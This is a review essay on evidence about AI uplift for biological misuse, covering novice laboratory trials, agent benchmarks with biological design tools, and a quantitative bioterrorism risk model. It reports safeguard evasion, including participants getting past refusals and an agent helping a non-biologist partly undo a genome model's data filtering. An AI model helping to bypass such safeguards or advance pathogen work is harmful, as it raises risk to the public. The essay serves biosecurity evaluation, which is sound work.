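Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for virologists and 5% for novices with only the internet. On a molecular biology test, however, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25%. The experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time.

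Novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices using such models. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That exception deserves little weight because a few participants found the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data for the test early.

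The models made no clear difference on one long virology design task, where the internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, so participants may not have needed a model to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is hard to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a count of refusals, since people do not always mention a problem. Some participants had experience testing models and writing prompts, so they may have been better at getting answers than ordinary beginners. The study covers a wide range of questions, but its range of users is narrow because only ten people answered the written questions.

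### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier, much smaller laboratory trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. They were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that took about three days.

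On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers then confirmed the protein in three samples from the o1 group and two from the internet group. The final difference was one person, and experts had briefly helped anyone who was stuck. The results are consistent with either some uplift or none.

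The researchers' observations may be more useful than the totals. In preliminary work, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that these studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people, because such trials will rarely be large enough for statistical tests. The Active Site trial, with 15 times as many participants, lends some support to their view.

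### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on questions about laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model in the original Virology Capabilities Test scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, reports that leading models match or exceed experts on these tasks. However, most beginners with access to such models failed in the laboratory.

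Beginners may have failed for several reasons, which lead to different expectations for the next trial. If they lacked hands-on skill, better models might help little. If the models gave them bad advice, newer models should help more. If they used the models badly, the benefit could grow as users gain experience, even without a new model.

Tacit knowledge is know-how people gain by doing and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise healthy cells by eye. Text may be a poor way to teach it. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which suggests watching somebody do the work was more useful than reading about it.

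In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The cell-culture results fit this view, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Success was much rarer in the other core tasks, though. Some of Jia and colleagues' evidence, such as the number of biology degrees awarded each year, also concerns people who had teachers, which the trial participants did not.

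Beginners may follow bad advice because they cannot tell that it is bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chatbot group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. This can be done entirely at a computer, so a good model should be able to help.

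The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having requested the correct materials. Because only 12 of them succeeded, practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people who had requested materials used the wrong pieces, and four more chose the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

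About two-thirds of the failures among people who had requested materials therefore involved a design mistake. The 41% may overstate how easy the practical part was, since people who got the design right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But 17 people with a workable design failed, so practical skill still mattered. The reanalysis suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge explains less of the failure on this task, but it covers only one of the three core tasks.

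Many participants may not have known how to get good answers from the chatbots. Four in ten people in the chatbot group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify the problem. Some hardly used the chatbots. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), suggests that such trials could underestimate what models can do in practice, because people may need longer to learn to use them and others may build useful tools around them.

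The trial offers little direct support for this explanation. People who used the chatbots more, or who uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But participants chose how much to use the chatbots, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

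The computer-based trial is better evidence that users are part of the problem. Its tasks required no manual laboratory skill, yet people still often got less out of the models than the models could produce alone. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Beginners in that trial seem to have lost points by overruling correct answers, whereas many in the laboratory were hurt by following wrong ones. Advice to trust models more, or less, would therefore not help everyone, because beginners usually cannot tell whether the model is right.

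The tests may also be too tidy. Experts write most of the questions, using the right technical terms and including details that a beginner might leave out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that many existing tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. In November 2026 the company introduced a set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data to address this. Such a test could bring scores closer to practical performance, but it would not show what a beginner does with the answer.

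### What newer models might change

The models in these trials are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes they found in the transcripts and handle poorly written prompts better, so they expect future trials to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable for the design part of DNA assembly, where wrong choices held back many people. It is less certain for the whole sequence, because participants with better designs would still have to carry them out.

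### The missing trials with experts

All the laboratory results so far come from beginners, who may be the wrong people to study. If beginners fail mainly because they lack practical skill and cannot judge the advice they get, models could help trained biologists much more than the Active Site trial suggests. OpenAI's 2024 study gives a slight hint of this, since biologists' accuracy scores rose by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by only 0.25.

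AI may also help experts less, because they have less to learn about established methods and some laboratory work takes time however good the advice is. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, *Scientific American*) describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This suggests that beginners' lack of skill is not the only reason for the gap. But the report concerns ordinary science, where a small average benefit could hide a large one for a particular project.

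Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial with experienced biologists. Hong and colleagues tested whether prior biology experience changed the effect of chatbots on participants' cell culture work and found no significant difference, but all their participants had little experience. Anthropic has tested people with doctorates, but on written tasks.

Righetti considers trials with experts essential but much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the aim is to create something new than when it is to follow an established procedure. Work closer to real weapons research also needs stricter oversight. He argues that researchers should start testing trial designs now, since they will probably need several attempts to get the methods right.

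## How much do added tools change the estimate?

The beginners in the laboratory trials asked chatbots for advice and then did the work themselves. An agent can do some of that work for them, so an estimate that includes tools has to cover the tasks the software can carry out as well as the information the model can provide.

### Floor and ceiling

Biosecurity researchers at first divided the risks between two kinds of AI. They thought chatbots would "raise the floor" by making existing knowledge easier for novices to use, while biological AI models would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous agents than they could before. One such biological model, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

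While biological AI models were hard to use, testers could reasonably examine chatbots with novices in mind and biological AI models with experts in mind. To use a biological model, a person had to know which one suited the problem, prepare the input, write code to run the model and interpret the technical output. Few novices could do all this, and the experts who could had less need for a chatbot.

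In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents are blurring the division between tools that help novices (raising the floor) and tools that help experts (raising the ceiling). Their article, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in April 2026, describes how an agent could change the risk from biological AI models by using existing models on someone's behalf, altering them to undo their safeguards, or helping to build new ones. An agent that runs design software for a novice could also let an expert try far more designs than before.

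### The case for testing combinations

In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues for testing agents and biological tools together, since each may look less capable alone. A model that fails a design problem in a chat window might solve it with the right software, and a novice who could not run that software unaided might be able to use it with an agent's help. The Forum recommends testing whether agents can complete long sequences of steps, recreate restricted tools from public information and modify tools that their developers had limited for safety.

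The brief draws on expert opinion and reports no experiments of its own. Its argument is plausible, but tools could also add little, either because the model can already do the task or because the tool's output is poor.

Scores on single steps can understate a tool's effect on a whole project. Suppose a project has eight steps and an agent completes each one 90% of the time. If failures are independent, the agent will finish the project about 43% of the time. If a tool raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will finish about 92% of the time.

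### Can agents run biological software?

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models released between February and April 2026. The RAND team first asked the models which tool they would choose for a job. Many scored about 80% when the question described only a function, such as designing a protein, but many scores fell to between 30% and 70% when it described a particular biological project. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The project questions were a separate set and may have been harder, so the drop does not prove that context confused the models.

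The team then asked agents to operate two tools, one that predicts the effects of changes to viral proteins and one that designs proteins. Most of the agents that agreed to try could operate them, though not reliably. Many failures came from a single mistake, such as mishandling a data file, that a person watching might have caught. Giving the agents more biological information did not consistently help, and on one of the harder tasks it seemed to make them perform worse. So even a user with deep biological knowledge might struggle to guess which details an agent needs.

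*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a longer protein-design project. The SecureBio team divided the project into a planning task and eight practical steps, and gave 15 somewhat older models ten attempts at each. Seven models refused everything. Of the other eight, only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on every practical step.

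Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole project by multiplying the success rates for the steps. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 100% on four steps, 60% on one, 50% on one and 30% on two, which gives a 2.7% chance of completing the project. This may be too high, because each step began with the correct results of earlier ones. However, someone who could recognise a failed step could run it again, which would raise the chance of success.

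Eleven experts, working without AI, attempted three of the tasks. The table shows average scores, with a maximum of 1.

| | Planning the project | Running a design tool | Choosing the best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| **All experts** | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| **Experts with the preferred tool experience** | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
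| **Other experts** | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The experts had only an hour for the plan, which may explain their low scores. Their results on the design tool are more informative. Those with the preferred experience did much better than the others, so unfamiliarity with the software seems to be a barrier that an agent could lower. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because there were so few experts.

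The open-weight models generally did worse than the two leading closed models, partly because Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before using any tools. When Cai and colleagues excluded those attempts, both models scored above 0.95 on running the design tool. A user who noticed the problem could simply have told the agent to continue, so a fully automatic test may underestimate what a person and an agent can do together.

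SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* found a larger advantage over experts. All eight models it tested beat the median expert on each of three tasks, two involving DNA design and one involving code for a laboratory robot. However, the experts had to solve every problem by programming, when many would normally use design software or work by hand. Some lost points through coding errors, so the results probably overstate the models' advantage in biology.

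### What tools add to a score

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with and without biological tools, a comparison that none of the studies above made. The researchers asked each model to propose small changes to proteins in 30 scenarios with potential for misuse. To avoid making anything dangerous, they scored the proposals against 187,695 laboratory measurements published by other scientists.

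The score measures how many standard deviations a proposal lies above the average measured change, with higher scores meaning more hazardous effects. Without tools, the models averaged 0.359. One round of revision with biological tools raised this to about 0.41, and up to four rounds raised it to 0.475. The share of proposals in the most hazardous tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with the 10% expected from random choices.

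The average effect seems modest, although Wang and colleagues call it a significant amplification of risk. The models had achieved about three-quarters of the final score without any tools, and some of the remaining quarter may have come from having several chances to revise their answers. The researchers tried to measure the effect of revision alone, but the results were too noisy to use.

Gains also varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing, and two models did slightly worse with tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which started with low scores, each gained about 0.2. Claude Fable 5 gained the most, 0.47, but it refused 87 of its 90 attempts, so that figure is based on very little data. Models with lower starting scores tended to gain more, which could mean that tools help weaker models catch up. Chance could also explain some of this pattern, because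 a model that scored low through bad luck would tend to score higher when tested again, even without tools.

A tool can also mislead an agent. In one scenario, the available software did not measure the property that mattered, and one of its signals pointed strongly in the wrong direction. Most models still did better with the tools, but two did noticeably worse. The benefit of tools therefore depends on whether the agent, or the person directing it, can tell when to ignore their output.

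These figures are not a worst case, because Wang and colleagues set the models to use little reasoning where they could and the models' ordinary safeguards remained active. Refusals are a problem for all the independent studies. Lee and colleagues could not properly test Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on one of their two tools, although they expected these to be among the most capable models. Developers can run the same tests on helpful-only versions, but outsiders usually cannot. Published estimates of what agents can do with biological tools may therefore leave out the combination of greatest concern, a leading model with good tools and no safeguards.

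The gains gpt-oss made from web browsing are a poor basis for estimating how much biological tools would add, because search and specialised software help in different ways.

### Altering existing models

Some developers of biological AI models filter hazardous data out of their training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but anyone can train an open-weight model further. In GovAI's case study, a non-biologist using a coding agent partly undid a genome model's data filtering in a weekend for about $760.

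Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk from that model low, because other public models already perform better on some tasks relevant to misuse. The improvement on data held back from training was also not statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence of how easy the work has become, but the person had worked as an AI engineer and could use published code that earlier researchers lacked. The experiment also did not compare this person with someone attempting the task without an agent.

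The paper warns more broadly that a safeguard may fail if it works only because retraining is difficult. It found that most leading AI companies test whether their chatbots provide dangerous biological information or help people operate biological tools. The companies do not appear to test systematically whether their agents help people alter or build such tools.

Developers of biological AI models rarely test them for misuse. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to run safety tests before release, but Righetti and colleagues report that developers have done so for fewer than 2.5% of releases. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov of the research group Epoch AI looked for safeguards of any kind, including risk evaluations, data filtering, refusals and access controls. They found that fewer than 3% of the more than 360 models in their dataset had any, although the most capable models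 tended to have more protection.

These percentages could exaggerate the problem, since many biological AI models may be of little use to an attacker. Looking only at the leading tools gives a better idea of how many deserve attention. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 as high concern and another 15 as needing case-by-case review, together almost half of the group.

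### Building new models, and the shortage of data

Building a biological AI model can take far less effort than building a leading chatbot. Righetti and colleagues cite Boltz-1, which three MIT graduate students built in four months and which matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy. If agents can do much of the programming, more people might be able to build specialised models, including harmful ones.

However, programming may not be the limiting factor in developing biological AI models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. The public collection of protein structures used to train it cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. An agent that automated the programming would not replace those experiments.

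NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, also describes data as a critical bottleneck. It reports that large biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data and that specialised tools often outperform them on particular tasks. These findings are a strong reason to doubt that better coding agents will quickly produce better biological AI models.

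A shortage of data is less reassuring for narrow tasks, some of which may need little of it. Righetti and colleagues also point out that companies and research funders are paying for new datasets, and that agents could help gather information now scattered across published papers. They conclude that data may be a strong bottleneck, but that this is uncertain. NTI adds that some of the most valuable data is now privately held, which could keep it from attackers but also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what models trained on it can do.

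Existing data can also be hard to use. Anthropic says AI agents have progressed more slowly in biology than in coding partly because databases are scattered and formats are inconsistent. Engineers can fix these problems much faster than laboratories can produce new measurements, so this part of the data problem may not last.

### From the computer to the laboratory

Robots could do some of the manual work that beginners failed at in the laboratory trials. In a small demonstration in *ABC-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three attempts. A person photographed the equipment, told the model what each container held, and passed back error messages until the code ran. The model did better than it had in simulation, perhaps because the person kept returning the real errors, whereas the model had not always checked its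 simulated work.

This result is not directly comparable with the low success rate for DNA assembly in Active Site's trial. The robot used a commercial kit that included a suitable test piece of DNA, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the beginners had chosen the wrong pieces. The demonstration shows that an agent can direct the physical assembly once someone has made the main design choices and provided a working robot.

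OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger project to make protein production cheaper. According to NTI, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, using the results of each round to plan the next. R&D World reports that only two of the 480 plates of experiments GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws.

It is harder to say how much of the scientific progress came from GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff improved some of the materials during the project, which contributed to the gains. The scientist whose record GPT-5 beat called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own published work. The project is good evidence that a model can manage many experiments of one kind in a well-equipped laboratory. It provides little evidence about whether a model could guide an unfamiliar project, or whether an attacker could get access to such a laboratory.

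NTI's experts say most "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers, can automate particular procedures but not the range of tasks a human researcher performs. They regard the gap between computing and physical work as a significant constraint. More flexible automated laboratories could remove much of the need for hands-on skill, and NTI expects this to be possible within two to five years.

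Agents would also need to decide what to do when an experiment gives an unclear result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records available at 20 decision points in real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. Agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

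A one-sentence hint showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. An expert who could give such hints might therefore get much more from an agent than a novice could. The scores may also be a little too low, since a sensible choice could lose points for differing from the laboratory's.

Better reasoning will not make every experiment faster. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed answer almost immediately and at negligible cost. A biological test may be slow and expensive and still give only part of the answer. If an agent produces a thousand designs instead of ten, someone still has to find out which of them work.

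### The missing comparisons

No published trial has measured what novices can make when they have agents, biological AI models and laboratory automation. Active Site's participants had chatbots but not this full set of tools, and no novices directed the agents in the RAND and SecureBio software tests. Testers had also installed the biological software in advance, so the results leave out installation, where beginners might get stuck. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the proteins their agents designed would work, and Cai and colleagues did no laboratory tests either.

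A proper test of the Frontier Model Forum's argument would compare four groups of people attempting the same harmless task: one with neither an agent nor biological tools, one with only the agent, one with only the tools, and one with both. The argument would gain support if having both improved performance by more than the sum of the separate benefits. Wang and colleagues compared models with and without tools, but had no human users and did not test the tools alone. Repeating the comparison with experts would help to show whether agents mainly increase what novices can achieve, what experts can achieve, or both.

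## How is a test result turned into a probability of an epidemic?

Tests and trials measure what models and people can do, but a government deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to know how likely an attack is and how much harm it would cause. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that a confident answer requires both a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test that account.

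Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (GovAI, 2025) is one of the few public attempts at the whole calculation. It covers only one threat, a "lone wolf" who makes a known virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. A lone wolf here means one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Because the estimate leaves out states, larger groups, and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, Righetti suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given ability.

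### Six numbers multiplied together

The model is a simple product:

A × L × O × R × E × D = expected deaths per year

A is the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money to equip a laboratory. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory, given how long they would keep trying. O is the share of those people who would also succeed in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the probability that an attack would cause at least 10,000 deaths, and D is the number of deaths if it did.

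The product of the first five numbers is the expected number of epidemics per year. When this product is far below one, it nearly equals the annual probability of an epidemic.

The report's summary tables wrongly describe O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The main text defines O as a success rate, and the arithmetic works only with that definition. For example, Righetti multiplies the roughly 33,000 biologists who could succeed in the laboratory by 65% to get 22,000 who could succeed overall.

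He does the calculation separately for biologists with laboratory-based doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject (called science graduates below), and everyone else. The table shows his rounded baseline inputs and their products.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: people with the money** | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
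| **L: laboratory success** | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| **O: real-world success** | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| **R: would try in a given year** | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| **E: attack becomes an epidemic** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The total is about 0.16% a year. Righetti's published figure is 0.15% because it is the median of 100,000 simulations that drew each input at random from a range. He gives three different values of O for science graduates, 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% for everyone without a doctorate would raise the total only to about 0.2%.

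Biologists with doctorates account for most of the baseline risk, although there are more than 100 times as many science graduates. Righetti assumes that these biologists are 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and 10 times as likely to try.

### Where the inputs come from

The evidence for A is fairly good because governments count degrees and measure wealth. Natural epidemics also provide data for D. Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million.

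Experts disagree much more about L. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. An earlier panel put the success rate at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and 0% to 5% for novices. Righetti also used a survey from another paper. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median answers implied success rates of about 11% for biologists with doctorates and 1% for science graduates.

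L depends heavily on persistence. Righetti assumes that, of the people who spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Most graduates who could succeed today are therefore the few who would keep going for at least a year. To raise the overall rate much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

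R, the share who would try, is probably the least certain input. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years in which a science graduate might have switched to an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach. He also compared epidemic terrorism with other rare violence, including attempts to assassinate US presidents. Some survey respondents gave rates thousands of times higher than his, and he thinks they may have misread the question.

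He estimates E by multiplying a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it and an 80% chance that it spreads, then rounding the product up to 20%. These figures come largely from private conversations, and he withholds some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking an input that affects the result as much as any other.

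### What happens when AI helps

Righetti's main scenario begins with two hypothetical studies. In the first, 100 science graduates have three months and a budget of $100,000 to make a virus about as complex as influenza. Half have the best available AI, including versions that do not refuse requests. The rest have the internet and AI roughly as good as the best models of 2023. The threshold is a success rate 10 percentage points higher in the group with the best AI. In the second study, graduates use AI to plan an attack, and the threshold is an average rating of "satisfactory" from a panel of security experts.

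The scenario therefore combines a worst-case assumption, that the model never refuses, with fairly ordinary users. Its results describe the risk before companies or governments add any safeguards.

Another scenario adds AI that can help discover a virus likely to spread as COVID-19 did. The table gives median estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets. The reviewers' estimates come from six experts and five superforecasters, except in the final column, which covers only the experts.

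| | Baseline | Help with laboratory work and planning | The same, plus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti** | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) | 1.3% (0.17%–15%) |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers** | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) | 0.8% (0.09%–7.2%) |
| **Expected deaths a year, Righetti** | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
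| **Expected deaths a year, reviewers** | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

In the main scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because the biologists, who account for most of the baseline risk, gain less from AI than the other groups.

The scenario also assumes much more than the 10-point increase that would trigger it. Righetti raises L from 1% to 11% for science graduates, but he also doubles it for biologists, raises it tenfold for everyone else, and doubles the share of people without doctorates who would try. With the rounded inputs above, changing only the graduates' success rate would raise the annual risk from 0.16% to about 0.47%, while all the changes together would raise it to about 1.1%. About two-thirds of the increase depends on assumptions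 that the laboratory trial would not test.

Help with planning, however, does not change O. Graduates who could make a virus without AI would be unusually capable, so they would probably be good at the practical side of an attack too. If AI let less capable graduates succeed in the laboratory as well, the average real-world success rate of those who could make a virus would fall. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel out this fall. This simplification is reasonable, but it means the model cannot isolate the effect of that help.

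The assumption that more people would try is one of the most important. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rose, to 10%, the model's median would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If only the share who try rose, to one in a million, the median would stay below 33,000. If both rose, it would exceed 100,000. Some reviewers declined to raise R in the AI scenario, and one called the change too speculative.

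AI that could help with discovery would mainly make an epidemic deadlier. In that scenario, Righetti raises E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million to 10 million. These changes increase the probability of an epidemic by only about a quarter but almost quadruple expected deaths.

### Medians, averages and dollars

The figures for "expected deaths" are medians, although the phrase usually refers to an average. A few simulations with very high death tolls raise the average but hardly affect the median. If the baseline results are roughly log-normal, like most of the inputs, a range of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies an average of about 9,000 a year, compared with the median of 2,000. The average is probably the better figure for comparing a safeguard's cost with the deaths it would prevent.

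Righetti also values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in the main scenario at about $100 billion, using the US government's figure of $8.75 million per life. His report lists other estimates of the value of a life, including one of $3 million based on global data, which would reduce the total to about $36 billion. A threshold in dollars therefore depends on a moral judgement about the value of a life as well as on the estimate of risk.

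### How much the reviewers agreed

The 11 reviewers' median estimates were close to Righetti's, and a little lower for the probability of an epidemic. But the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before making their own estimates, which probably moved their estimates closer to his. He had tried to recruit experts with different views, and some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same input that did not overlap.

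Uncertainty grew with each step of the calculation. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths.

### Changing only the model

Righetti's formula can also illustrate, though not forecast, what the Active Site trial would imply if everything except the AI model's effect on laboratory success stayed the same. The annual risk is proportional to L, so multiplying everyone's L by 1.42, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for a typical task, raises the risk from 0.15% to about 0.21%. Using the estimate's upper limit of 2.62 gives about 0.39%, and using its lower limit of 0.74 gives about 0.11%.

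The trial tested only novices, though. If the multiplier applies only to people without doctorates, the effect is much smaller.

| | Multiplier for L | Applied to everyone | Applied only to people without doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower limit** | 0.74 | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| **Central estimate** | 1.42 | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| **Upper limit** | 2.62 | 0.39% | 0.21% |

All these figures are well below the 1.0% in the threshold scenario, but that scenario also changes the success rate of biologists and the number of people who try. A fairer comparison is with the 0.47% that results from changing only the graduates' success rate.

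The multiplier of 1.42 is also for a single typical task, but L covers the whole job. Using the trial's core-sequence estimate of 1.32 instead would give an annual risk of about 0.20%, with a range of 0.10% to 0.35%. Even that sequence was not the whole job, because it ended with a harmless virus and the organisers supplied the materials.

The trial's result looks less reassuring as a difference than as a ratio. Righetti's threshold, a rise from 1% to 11%, is an elevenfold increase, far above anything compatible with the trial. But it is also a rise of 10 percentage points, and the upper limit for the trial's core sequence is close to that on easier tasks, at almost nine points (from 6.6% to about 15.5%). Applying the trial's ratio to Righetti's harder task assumes that AI would multiply a very low success rate by the same amount, which nobody has tested.

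The choice of multiplier affects the absolute risk much less than uncertainty in the other inputs does. The trial's upper limit is about 3.5 times its lower limit, while the upper end of Righetti's baseline range is 70 times the lower end. The ratio between two scenarios is more reliable than the absolute risk because an error in E, for example, affects both scenarios equally if AI does not change E.

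### What forecasters learned from the trial

Instead of building a model, researchers can ask people for the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, did this before and after the Active Site results came out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

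The median forecaster predicted that 27% of novices with chatbots would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. For the internet group, the median prediction was 12% and the result was 6.6%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but there were only 17 of them, and the differences between forecaster groups were not statistically significant.

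Before seeing the results, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Accidents counted as well as attacks, and the outbreak had to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

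This is a small change for people who had overestimated the success rate with chatbots about fivefold. It may be reasonable, because novices using AI contribute only part of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, and the trial would not change the likelihood of laboratory accidents or attacks by experts.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a possible repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of people with chatbots succeeded and 5% of those without them did, the median forecast for a large outbreak was 0.7%. If only 5% of the chatbot group succeeded, the median was 0.3%. So the forecasters thought that a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the risk.

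In Righetti's formula, multiplying L by five for everyone without a doctorate and leaving the biologists unchanged also doubles the annual risk. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the forecasters were considering a wider range of causes. But in both cases risk rises much less than novices' skill, because novices initially account for a minority of the risk.

The forecasters' estimates were also closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. However, the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial results, and people who see the same numbers can converge without becoming more accurate.

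### Forecasts about safeguards

In an earlier survey, which Righetti used for some of his inputs, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how particular AI abilities would change the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to the institute's summary, the median expert's baseline was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

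Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to test o3 and found that the model had reached that level by April 2025.

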